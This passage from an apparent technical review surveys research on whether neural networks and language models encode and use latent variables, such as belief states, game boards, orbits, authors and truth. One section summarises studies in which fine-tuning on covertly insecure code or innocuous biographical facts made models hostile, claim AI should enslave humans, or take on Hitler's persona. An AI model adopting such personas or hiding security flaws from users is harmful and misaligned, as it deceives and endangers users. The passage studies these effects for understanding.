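*What Should Embeddings Embed?* (Zhang, Li and Griffiths, 2024) gives a general argument for expecting results like these. A network's *embedding* of a sequence is the vector of activations from which it calculates the next forecast. If the forecasts are perfect, the embedding must contain a sufficient statistic, such as the counts for coin flips or the belief state for a hidden Markov model. A sceptic can therefore object that finding a belief state with a probe only confirms that the network predicts well, which we already knew.

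Experiments in the same paper show that an embedding can summarize the input without storing all of it. Zhang and colleagues trained three-layer transformers on hidden Markov models with four states and 64 symbols. A linear probe could identify the most probable next state from the embedding 91% of the time. After the network had read one more symbol and this prediction was out of date, a probe could recover it only 67% of the time. Some of their other comparisons are less informative because the probe's target depended on a symbol the network had not yet read. They also trained a transformer on numbers from normal distributions. After ten numbers, a probe could recover the mean and spread of all ten and the exact value of the tenth, but it did poorly on the values of the other nine.

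Contrary to the objection, a transformer can forecast well without its embeddings distinguishing every belief state. An embedding only has to contain the forecast for the next symbol, and several belief states can lead to the same forecast. The differences between those states affect later forecasts, but the transformer doesn't have to store them, because it can look back at the earlier symbols.

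Shai and colleagues tested this with a second process, which emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and then starts again. A forecaster who knows where a group begins and has seen its first bit will make the same forecast for the second bit either way, because the second is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But if the first bit was 0, the third will match the second, and if it was 1, the third will be the opposite. A forecaster who doesn't know where the groups begin can be in 36 different belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next bit.

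Shai and colleagues recovered these belief states with a linear probe, but only when they gave it the activations from all the layers together. The final layer had lost some of the distinctions, as one might expect, since it only has to produce the next forecast. Distances between the recovered belief states matched distances between the ideal ones closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and distances between next-bit forecasts much less well (R² = 0.31). The comparison somewhat favours belief states, because they fitted the probe to them. But if the network had kept only its next forecast, the probe could not have distinguished belief states that give the same forecast.

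Good prediction also doesn't require the representation to be linear. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the same task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. Training could have produced a network like that, but the trained transformer does represent them linearly.

### Data from several sources

Training text for language models comes from many sources, but each document usually comes from just one. A text that begins "Do not make" could come from an instruction manual or an argument on Reddit, and these would continue differently. A good predictor therefore has to infer both the source and whatever is changing within the document. Ray, Riechers and Shai (2026), in *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition*, built a small version of this problem from two Mess3 processes with different settings. Each sequence came entirely from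 one process, and both processes used the same three symbols, so no single symbol was enough to identify the source.

The ideal belief state now covers six hidden states, three for each source. To find it, we work out the beliefs for each source as if it were the only one, then multiply them by that source's probability. For example, if the first source has probability 0.8 and, given that source, its three states have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first three entries are 0.40, 0.24 and 0.16. As evidence for one source builds up, its triangle of beliefs grows and the other's shrinks towards a point.

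Ray and colleagues found this pattern in a four-layer transformer. A linear map accounted for about 98.5% of the variation in the ideal beliefs on new sequences, compared with about 45% for an untrained network. The untrained result shows how much a probe can recover from the traces of recent symbols that even random weights pass along.

This result also answers the objection better than the original Mess3 experiment did. A forecast over three symbols has only two independent numbers, while a belief state over six hidden states has five. The network therefore represented distinctions that matter only for later symbols. Ray and colleagues point out that it could have arranged them differently, by storing the probability of each source separately from the beliefs about that source's states. The pattern also appeared most cleanly when they started training from small weights, so it may depend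 on details of training.

### Storing several hidden variables separately

A text usually has several hidden features, such as its language, its topic and its author's mood. If there are five, each with three possible values, they have 243 combinations, so a full belief state has 242 independent numbers. A separate belief about each feature needs only two numbers, or ten in total.

Keeping a separate belief about each hidden variable loses no accuracy if the variables are independent given the observations, but it can if an observation connects them. Suppose two independent hidden bits are each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Half the time, a report gives both bits correctly, and otherwise it gives two random bits. If the report is "1, 1", each hidden bit is 1 with probability 0.75. Multiplying these separate beliefs gives a probability of 0.5625 that both bits are 1. The correct probability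 is 0.625, because the report was either right about both bits or uninformative about both.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested which form a network learns. They ran five small processes side by side, three of them versions of Mess3, and gave each combination of their symbols its own token, 432 in all. Nothing in the data indicated that each token stood for five separate symbols.

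Accounting for 95% of the variation in the network's activations took about 100 dimensions before training and 11 after. Separate beliefs would need 10, and a full belief state 135. The researchers also varied one process while holding the other four fixed, to find which directions in the activations belonged to it. The main directions for different processes were nearly at right angles to each other. Results were similar in a network with 480 numbers per position, which had ample room for all 242 dimensions, so a shortage of space doesn't explain the separation. The network also learned separate beliefs when each process depended on the ones before it, as long as the hidden states were still independent given the observed tokens.

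They then replaced some of the tokens with random ones so that separate beliefs would be inaccurate, much as in the example of the two bits. With 20% of tokens replaced, the network stayed close to the ten-dimensional form. With more noise, it reached that form within a few hundred training steps and only later expanded to a more accurate one. The ten-dimensional form makes the network's forecasts worse than the ideal representation would, so good prediction can't explain why the network uses it. This is also further evidence against the premise that training finds whatever helps prediction, at least early on.

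Part of the preference may come from how transformers produce their output. A transformer's token scores are the logarithms of the tokens' probabilities, apart from a constant. For independent processes, the logarithm of a combined token's probability is the sum of the logarithms for its parts, so using a few separate directions for each process is an easy way to get the forecast right. Shai and colleagues also note that each process's beliefs correspond exactly to the forecast for its next symbol, so this experiment doesn't separate beliefs from forecasts as the one with random bits did.

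### A hidden variable planted in English

All these sequences are far simpler than language, and nobody can calculate the ideal belief state for real text. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, avoided this problem by adding a known hidden variable to text generated by a language model, Gemma 2 2B. Jerpelea took eight unrelated directions from a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into thousands of directions. While Gemma generated text, Jerpelea kept pushing its activations along one of the eight, which slightly changed its word choice.

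The eight directions are the values of the hidden variable, and they form a ring. At each token, the current direction stays the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise changes to one of its two neighbours, so a direction lasts about 20 tokens on average. Jerpelea also made each new token depend only on the visible text and the current direction. This made it possible to calculate the belief state of an ideal observer who knows the ring and all of Gemma's probabilities.

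A new transformer with 110 million parameters was then trained on about 100 million tokens of this text. The table compares it with another network trained on text with the same eight directions but no ring, because each change was equally likely to lead to any of the other seven. Jerpelea tested both networks on text with the ring.

| Predictor | Fit to the ideal beliefs (R²) | Current direction identified |
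|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | 1 | 76.2% |
| Network trained with the ring | 0.49 | 57.7% |
| Network trained without the ring | 0.41 | 52% |

Both networks did well, since guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Most of the fit comes from recognising the eight styles of text, and information about the ring adds only 0.08. Passages before a document's first change of direction support this reading, because information about the ring doesn't help there and the two networks performed equally well. A third network, trained on text that Gemma wrote without interference, had a low R² but still identified the direction more often than chance, presumably because the eight directions already occur in ordinary writing.

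Jerpelea also tested whether the network arranges the eight values themselves in a ring, by averaging the activations for each value to get eight points. The points initially formed a ring in the right order, but this was misleading because the text just before each passage usually came from a neighbouring value, and traces of it would pull neighbours together. When Jerpelea used only the text before the first change, the obvious ring disappeared. A circular pattern still accounted for 38% of the variation between the points, and the true order fitted best of the 2,520 possible ways to order eight values around a ring. In the two comparison networks, the true order fitted about as well as the average order.

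Jerpelea's careful experiment comes closer than the others to ordinary text with a known answer. But it covers only one ring, one set of directions and one writer, and Jerpelea didn't test whether the network uses the belief state to make its forecasts.

### Processes that a model meets only in its prompt

The networks so far were all trained on the process they were predicting, but an ordinary language model has to work out an unfamiliar process from its prompt. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one closely matched that distribution. A linear classifier could identify the distribution's mean from the model's activations, choosing among nine values from 300 to 700, with 87% accuracy in the first layer and 99% in the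 last.

As the average rose from 300 to 700, the model's activations moved along a curve. Sarfati and colleagues tried to move the model's forecasts from an average of 300 to 500 by adding half the difference between its typical activations for 300 and 700. The average moved, but the forecasts became much too spread out. When they moved the activations along the curve instead, the spread stayed close to the correct value of 100.

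The edits changed the forecasts as intended, but this is weak evidence that the model uses a latent variable. Sarfati and colleagues edited the last layer, just before the model produces its forecast, so they may have changed the forecast directly rather than an estimate behind it. There was also little uncertainty left to represent, because after 400 numbers with a spread of 100, the average is uncertain by only about 5.

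When the average jumped from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers, Llama's predicted average reached the new level much sooner than that of a Bayesian who assumes that the distribution never changes. The Bayesian's estimate would still have been about 336 after another 100 numbers. The spread of Llama's predictions widened after the jump and took about 300 numbers to recover. Llama adjusted even faster after repeated jumps, as if it had learned that jumps were likely.

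*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open language models, with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, on sequences from 75 hidden Markov models. As the prompts grew longer, the language models' forecasts generally approached those of an ideal observer who knew the process. In Qwen3 1.7B, a linear probe given enough of the activations could recover the ideal observer's belief state for a three-state process almost perfectly from layer 1 onwards.

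They then tested whether the model used the information the probe had found. They took pairs of sequences with different most probable hidden states, and used one sequence to change the activations at the end of the other. In one version they copied all of a layer's activations at that position, and in another they copied only the few directions in which the activations varied most. In the strictest version, they made the smallest edit that would change the probe's estimate to the other sequence's belief state. All three methods could change the model's forecast to the one the new belief state implied.

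In the first few layers, however, none of the edits worked when the hidden state changed slowly and the symbols were noisy, even though the probe did well there. The later layers probably recomputed the answer from the original symbols. A belief state can therefore be present in activations without affecting the forecast. Dai and colleagues report a second example, OLMo 2 1B, in which the probe worked but no edit did. That case is less clear, because they judged the edits against the ideal forecast, and OLMo predicted these sequences poorly even without edits.

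Dai and colleagues also doubt that the models update a belief state one symbol at a time. They repeated the edits with quantities from simpler methods, and the most effective came from a *soft n-gram*, which predicts from the last few symbols using weights learned from the prompt. They conclude that language models approximate ideal inference with a limited window of recent symbols, even when a longer memory would predict better. A one-layer transformer that they trained on a single process behaved similarly, with output weights that nearly matched those of the best predictor based on the last eight symbols. Using a limited window is consistent with near-ideal forecasts because in many processes, including the two-coin dealer, old symbols hardly affect the prediction.

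These interventions have the same weakness as the original Mess3 result. In the main tests, the processes had four hidden states and four symbols, so the forecast for the next symbol usually determined the belief state, and changing one changed the other. The process with random bits would allow a better test. After a first bit of 0, a researcher could edit the activations to what they would be after a 1. The forecast for the second bit should stay at one half, but the forecast for the third should reverse. If the third forecast didn't reverse, the network would probably be computing it from the first bit itself instead of from the stored belief state.

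## What language models trained on ordinary text infer about the world and the author

Nobody can calculate an ideal belief state for ordinary text, so researchers look for particular hidden quantities that should help with prediction, such as the state of the world that a text describes, the kind of person who wrote it, or whether its statements are true.

### A board that the network never sees

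The clearest evidence about states of the world comes from the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each token named the square where a player had put a disc. The network never received the rules or the board, so the board is a latent variable, though an unusual one because the moves determine it exactly.

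After training, Othello-GPT's most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorization can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

They then trained probes to recover the contents of each square from the activations. A linear probe was wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than its 27% error rate on a network with random weights. A probe that was itself a small neural network was wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% on random weights.

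To test whether Othello-GPT uses its information about the board, researchers edited its activations until the probe's output changed for one square. They tried this on 2,000 positions, half of which could never arise in legal play. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting each illegal move predicted and each legal move missed as an error. The original predictions averaged 2.68 errors for possible positions and 2.59 for impossible ones. After the edits, these averages fell to 0.12 and 0.06. This strongly supports the claim that the network uses the information, because its predictions changed to match the edited board even for positions that could not have appeared in training.

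One doubt was that a neural network used as a probe might itself compute the board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg re-examined the same model in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they resolved the doubt by showing that a linear probe works if it labels discs "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of black and white. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn, so its colour can't be computed as a weighted sum of ownership and turn. Editing the model's activations along the linear directions also changed its predicted moves.

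*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compares each probe's score with a *floor*, the score that a simple model can reach from the input alone. For Othello, the simple model uses who placed each disc but ignores all the flips. It labels 81% of squares correctly as mine, yours or empty, while the linear probe gets 99%, so the activations contain the results of the flips. With black and white labels instead of mine and yours, the floor is 80% and the linear probe gets only 74%, so that probe's score is no evidence that the network represents more than who placed each disc.

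Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the result from one small network to seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They trained each model on Othello and found that all of them learned the layout of the board and represented it in similar ways.

### Many local rules

Researchers who examined Othello-GPT's internals in 2024 found many separate rules, each for a small part of the board, so the network doesn't seem to work out the board by one general procedure. For example, if the last move was at A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron pushes the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". The neuron doesn't respond to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. It fires wrongly when B4 or C4 belongs to the other player, and later layers have to correct the mistake. In the second half of the network, the researchers found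 610 neurons that each detect patterns that make one particular move legal. Their best guess was that the network is a "bag of heuristics", although they couldn't rule out that it also contains a more general method.

The design of a transformer partly explains this. A person would update the previous board after every move. A transformer that did so would need at least one more layer for each move, because a result from one layer is available only to later layers. Othello-GPT has eight layers, and a game can have 60 moves, so the network has to work out each board almost from scratch. Adding up many imperfect rules is one way to do that in few layers.

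These rules are compatible with the editing experiments. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as first updating its representation of the board and then using that representation to predict legal moves. The first step could consist entirely of local rules and still produce a representation that the second step uses.

### Orbits without gravity

A harder test is whether a network can use what it has learned for a new task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet in our own solar system, giving it 1% of the true forces as examples. It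 predicted the remaining forces poorly.

They also fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the gravitational force in 10,000 solar systems, then searched for the formula that best matched its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The search found a different, meaningless formula for each of five samples. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. When a simpler model received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law.

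Part of this test may have been impossible to pass. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but its mass hardly affects its orbit, so the network could infer the planet's acceleration from the orbit but very little about the force. This objection is weaker for our own solar system, where the network could have learned each planet's mass from the examples.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar weakness in networks trained on Othello. They gave each board position a random label, fine-tuned a network on a few labelled games, and checked how it labelled other games. A network that relied on the position would give the same label to any two games that reached it. A transformer trained to predict moves scored 0.703 on this test, where 1 is perfect, and one without that training scored 0.708. The transformer trained on moves was also more likely than the other to give different positions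 the same label, especially positions with the same legal moves.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) attributes this preference to training. Learning to predict the next move directly strengthens a network's representation of the squares that affect which moves are legal. It strengthens the representation of a square that doesn't matter yet only indirectly, for example because that square will help predict later moves. So Othello-GPT can use its internal board to predict moves, as the edits showed, even if the board isn't what it learns from most easily in a new task.

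In their reply, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the orbit network failed because of how it received its data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token, so at the start of training the network had no information that bin 3,000 was next to bin 3,001. Even after training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from the token vectors with an R² of only 0.86, and a network can't work out gravity without accurate distances.

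Liu and colleagues instead gave small transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to keep errors from building up. What the networks represented depended on how many past positions they could use.

| Positions available | Probe's fit to the force (R²) | Probe's fit to the shape of the orbit (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

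The activations of the network with 100 positions described an ellipse, as in Johannes Kepler's account of the planets, and its long-range predictions were better than those of the network with two. The shape of an orbit is a good latent variable because, like a coin's bias, it stays fixed and helps predict the rest of the sequence. Vafa's team had looked for the latent variable physicists prefer, but it wasn't the most useful one for the network's task.

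These results support only the encoding claim, because Liu and colleagues used probes without editing anything. The finding about force is also weaker than it looks. The sun's pull was the same in all their simulations, so the force on a planet depended only on its current position, which the network received as input.

### Shortcuts and latent variables

The difference between a set of shortcuts and a latent variable is mostly one of degree. Suppose several clues, such as a kennel, a lead and barking, each make words such as "dog", "fur" and "vet" more likely. A network could connect every clue directly to every word, or it could connect all the clues to a single quantity and that quantity to all the words. The second network has a latent variable for dogs, even if each connection is a crude rule of thumb.

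Many networks will be somewhere in between, with some clues affecting predictions through the shared quantity and others affecting them directly. It is more useful to call a quantity a latent variable the more kinds of evidence affect it and the more predictions depend on it. Othello's board is a good example, since many rules contribute to each square, and changing one square alters the network's predictions about several moves.

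The two explanations conflict when they imply different results for an edit. If the model predicted words directly from all the clues, editing a supposed "dog" quantity would change nothing. The explanations can also imply different results on new tasks. Vafa's network gave five different force laws for five samples, which suggests that no single quantity in it represented gravity.

### Places and dates

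Ordinary text seldom gives coordinates, but the location of a place helps to predict which other places, languages and foods a text will mention. For *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for this information in Llama 2 models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. They ran place names through the models, recorded the activations at the last token of each name, and fitted linear probes for latitude and longitude. They also fitted probes for dates, such as the release dates of songs, films and books.

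A place's name can hint at its location. A reader who has never heard of a town ending in "-grad" can guess that it is not in Brazil. Garg measured how much of the probes' success such clues could explain. A simple model that received only short strings of letters from each name predicted coordinates with an R² of 0.61 for places around the world and 0.46 for places in the United States. The probes closed 63% to 77% of the gap between these scores and a perfect score, so the activations contain much more information about location than the spelling does.

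For places in New York City, however, the floor was 0.33, and the probes scored 0.22 for the smallest Llama model and 0.36 for the largest. Many of those names contain a borough or a street number. The probes are therefore not good evidence that the models have a map of the city.

The models also represent dates in an orderly way. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) fitted a curve in Llama 2 7B's activations that follows the release dates of about 29,500 works from 1950 to 2020.

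The probes support the encoding claim. To test whether the model uses what it encodes, Gurnee and Tegmark also fixed the activation of a single neuron that tracks dates, which could change the decade the model predicted for a work. This is some evidence that the model uses its encoding of dates, but it is much narrower than the Othello result, where thousands of edits each had a precise expected effect on several moves.

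### Who is writing

In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), Jacob Andreas proposed that a language model infers properties of the person likely to have written a text, such as their beliefs and goals, and predicts what that person would write next. The training data come from many authors who disagree, so knowing about the author should improve the model's predictions.

Suppose half of all writers are careful and get 10% of their facts wrong, and the other half are careless and get 40% wrong. The chance that an unknown writer's first claim is wrong is 25%. If it is wrong, the chance that the writer is careless rises to 80%, and the chance that the next claim is wrong rises to 34%. After two errors, the chance of a third is 38%. A model that predicts well should therefore continue a text full of mistakes with more mistakes, even if its activations contain the right answers.

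Striking evidence comes from fine-tuning. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't tell the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. For example, the fine-tuned model said that AI should enslave humans.

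A control experiment suggests why. The researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a computer security class. Models fine-tuned on this data did not become hostile. The code was equally insecure in both experiments, but it suggested that the assistant had bad intentions only in the original one. We would expect this result if fine-tuning changed the model's estimate of what kind of character the assistant is.

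A follow-up by the same group, *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), changed a different property of the author. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to give outdated names for birds, it answered some unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century, such as by calling the telegraph a major recent invention. In another experiment, they fine-tuned a model on 90 facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. Each fact was harmless and fitted many other people, but the model took on Hitler's persona. As with the imaginary coins in *Connecting the Dots*, the model had to combine many examples to find what they had in common.

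In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning on bad examples. One direction that became more active had previously responded most to quotations from morally questionable characters. Pushing the original model's activations along this direction made it give harmful answers, and pushing a fine-tuned model's activations the other way reduced its harmful answers. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behaviour.

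This is good evidence that one internal quantity affects many kinds of answer, which supports the claims about encoding and use. Calling that quantity a persona is an interpretation, since it could also be a general tendency towards harmful text. Because fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, these experiments don't show how well a model infers an unfamiliar author from a single prompt.

A language model might also infer attributes of its user. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen, Wu and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Llama 2's chat version to estimate a user's age, gender, education and social class. The probes were right 94% to 98% of the time. But Garg found that a simple classifier given only the words of the conversation was right 92% to 98% of the time. A language model had written the conversations after being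 told to play a particular kind of user, so the wording revealed the user's attributes. The model may well represent these attributes, but this experiment doesn't show whether it does.

### Whether a statement is true

Knowing what is true should also help a model predict text, because people usually write true things about settled matters. Levinstein and Herrmann tested two methods for finding a marker of truth in activations. The first, from Azaria and Mitchell, trains a probe on statements labelled true or false. Levinstein and Herrmann applied it to LLaMA 30B, with statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts. Probes trained on the other topics classified statements about scientific facts correctly 81% to 83% of the time.

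They then added "not" to some of the statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes' accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. A probe that ignored "not" completely would have scored about 18%, so these probes seem to have partly ignored it. Adding the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to between 53% and 60%.

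Their explanation is that many properties coincide with truth in such data, including being commonly believed, or being true and containing no negation. More varied data would rule out some of these properties, but researchers can label only statements whose truth is clear, which excludes claims like "France is hexagonal". A probe for "true and easy to check" would therefore do as well as a probe for truth in every available test.

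The second method, from Burns and colleagues, needs no labels. It looks for a quantity that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation. In Levinstein and Herrmann's tests, the probes met this condition simply by detecting whether the sentence contained a negation.

Later probes have done better. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements about cities together with their negations, then tested them on negated statements about Spanish-to-English translations. The probes were right 96% to 99% of the time. Garg confirms that wording doesn't explain this result, since a classifier given only the text did no better than chance on the new statements. Wording does explain some other results, such as those for statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, where the same kind of classifier was right 97% to 99% of the time.

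Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models against all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements for belief. They applied linear probes to each model's main activations and to single *attention heads*, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one token to another. In large models, the probes were accurate, and pushing activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior. Training probes on varied data produced directions that worked across subjects. Coherence, the requirement the negation test bears on most directly, was only moderate.

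Their results support the claims that models encode and use something close to truth. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) adds evidence of use. Pushing activations along a truth direction switched a model's "true" and "false" labels in almost every case, except for Qwen on most data. But a direction that only represents being about to answer "true" would pass that test too. To rule out that the direction represents common belief instead of truth, a test would need claims that the model has good evidence for but most people get wrong.

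### One belief behind many answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), Smolin and Wilder looked for beliefs in language models using only their behaviour. They gave the models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which way the result of a social science experiment will go. They asked 16 questions about each case, some asking for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to order a test.

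Many of the decisions were the same problem in different words. A bet that wins 2 points if an event happens and loses 1 point otherwise is worth taking if the event's probability is above 1/3. The same threshold applies to diagnosing a disease when missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm. A model with a consistent belief should make the same choice both times.

Smolin and Wilder assumed that each case has one hidden number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, and that the 16 answers are independent given z. This has the same structure as the model for exam scores, with z in place of a student's ability and the prompts in place of questions. The chance of choosing to act must rise with z:

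log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β · log(z / (1 − z))

Here p is the probability of acting, and α and β are constants for each question, with β positive. The value of z was estimated from some of the answers and used to predict the others.

For the most capable models, the predictions ordered 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions stayed accurate when the researchers fitted the formula on two areas and tested it on the third. Allowing two hidden numbers per case did not detectably improve the predictions. Weaker models were much less consistent, and their choices often depended on whether the prompt described a decision as a bet.

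This strongly supports the behavioural claim. It is stronger evidence than accurate next-token prediction because one number predicts the answers to very different questions. But it doesn't show that the model represents that number in its activations, since a model might compute each answer separately from the same obvious symptoms and the answers would still agree.

Smolin and Wilder's results also suggest that such a belief depends partly on the particular conversation. They had two models reason about a case several times and state a probability after each attempt. About half of the variation in the probabilities for the same case came from differences in the preceding reasoning.

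### When edited beliefs barely change a decision

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) looked for beliefs in the activations of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B while the models played games with hidden information. In the simplest game, two players repeatedly choose A or B. The opponent chooses A with a fixed probability that the model isn't told, so the opponent behaves like a biased coin. The other games were a version of poker and The Chameleon, in which players try to identify the one person who doesn't know a secret word.

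Linear probes were more accurate than the models' own statements for four of the five hidden quantities the researchers tested. The exception was the secret word, for which they had to use a different kind of probe. They call what the probes recover "internal beliefs", but, as in the coin experiments, a probe could be turning a count into a probability that the model never calculates.

The interventions are another reason for caution. In the simplest game, Sobotka and colleagues pushed the model's activations towards a different belief about the opponent, and its choices moved in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. For gpt-oss 20B in poker, the figure was close to 50%. Writing the probe's estimate into the prompt changed the models' choices much more, but didn't consistently earn them more points.

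These results support the encoding claim but only weakly support the use claim. The researchers conclude that the models have fairly accurate beliefs but often fail to act on them. Some of their evidence fits this well. For instance, the models often gave the best reply to the opponent a probability above 0.9 when it was the first option in the prompt, but were much less likely to choose it when it was the second. Alternatively, the edits may have missed what the models use. Later layers could have recomputed the opponent's strategy from the list of past moves, as in the experiments with hidden Markov models.

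The two studies measured different things, although they seem to disagree about whether a model's stated probabilities are a good guide to its beliefs. Smolin and Wilder found that the best models' stated probabilities predict their other answers well, while Sobotka and colleagues compared stated beliefs with the truth. A model's stated estimate can be inaccurate and still predict its other answers. The studies also tested different models. Smolin and Wilder's strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra, is proprietary, so outside researchers can't probe or edit its activations to find out whether a single internal quantity produces its consistent answers.

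## Language models built with explicit latent variables

Engineers can design a latent variable into a language model instead of searching a trained network for one. If latent variables help a network as much as they help a statistician, a language model built around one should do better than an ordinary model of the same size.

Researchers use the word "latent" for two different things. A *random latent variable*, such as the coin's bias, has a prior and remains uncertain after the data are observed, so predictions have to average over its possible values. A *hidden vector* is a list of activations that a network calculates from its input, so the same input always gives the same vector. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) describes a system whose developers turned a random latent variable into hidden vectors. They trained a variational autoencoder, whose encoder gives a probability distribution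 over codes, then kept only the average of each distribution as a target for another network.

### A transformer with a random code

Fleuret designed the Free Transformer, which has a random latent variable, to avoid the complications he had illustrated with noisy copies of a hidden bit. When generating text, the model works like an ordinary transformer up to the middle layer, where it picks one of 65,536 equally likely codes (16 random bits) for each token. It adds a vector for that code to the information that the next layer can look up. The remaining layers then calculate the next token's probabilities as usual. Later positions can use earlier codes, so a code near the start could determine whether a film review will be favourable.

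Training is harder because training texts don't come with codes, and there are far too many possible sequences of codes to sum over. Fleuret therefore adds an encoder, which infers a suitable code for each position from the whole text, including the words that come later. The rest of the network uses these codes to predict each token, and training adjusts both parts together. The encoder shares the first half of the network and needs only one extra layer, which adds about 3% to the computation. After training, the program uses the encoder only to choose codes for a prompt.

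The encoder has access to the next token, so it could write that token into the code. To discourage this, training penalises the encoder for any information it passes on beyond a free allowance. The encoder uses none of the allowance if it leaves all 16 bits of a code to chance, and one bit if it fixes one of them.

Fleuret tried different allowances per token on his strings of 64 characters, in which a repeated letter starts at a random place among scattered exclamation marks. It takes about 6 bits to specify the starting place and about 22 to specify the exclamation marks. With 1/64 of a bit per token, or about 1 bit for the whole string, the network behaved like an ordinary transformer. With 1/8 of a bit per token, or about 8 bits for the string, the code determined the starting place. With 1 bit per token, it also determined the exclamation marks. With 8 bits per token, the encoder put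 the entire string into the code. The network then generated garbled strings because it had learned to rely on informative codes but received random ones during generation.

The same thing happened with real text when the code was allowed 4 bits per token. The ordinary 8-billion-parameter model's loss was about 2.6 bits per token, so 4 bits were enough to identify each token. The training loss fell sharply, and so did the test scores. This is the opposite of posterior collapse, in which the decoder ignores the code.

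For the main comparison, Fleuret trained two models with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens. One was an ordinary transformer and the other a Free Transformer with an allowance of half a bit. The last column averages the difference over the final third of training, when scores were still fluctuating.

| Test | Ordinary | Free Transformer | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (HumanEval+) | 0.268 | 0.299 | +0.011 |
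| Programming (MBPP) | 0.428 | 0.440 | +0.025 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.321 | 0.331 | +0.016 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 0.592 | 0.623 | +0.029 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 0.707 | 0.748 | +0.044 |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 0.799 | 0.799 | +0.001 |
| Science (ARC-Challenge) | 0.542 | 0.535 | −0.002 |
| Reading (RACE, high school) | 0.473 | 0.463 | −0.007 |

On eight further tests, the final scores were within about 1 point of each other, with no consistent winner.

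Some of the gains are small enough to be due to chance. HumanEval+ has 164 problems, so the final difference is five problems, and the difference on GSM8K is about 12 questions out of 1,319. The gains on MMLU and CommonsenseQA are more convincing, but in shorter runs they varied irregularly with the allowance. After 200 billion tokens, the ordinary model scored 0.356 on CommonsenseQA, while Free Transformers with allowances of 1/4, 1/2, 1 and 2 bits scored 0.292, 0.450, 0.346 and 0.324. That looks like variation between runs, and Fleuret reports only one run per setting. But he chose half a bit based on these results, and the advantage reappeared in the longer run. He also kept training settings that engineers had tuned for the ordinary model, so tuning them for the Free Transformer might improve its results. No other group seems to have published a replication.

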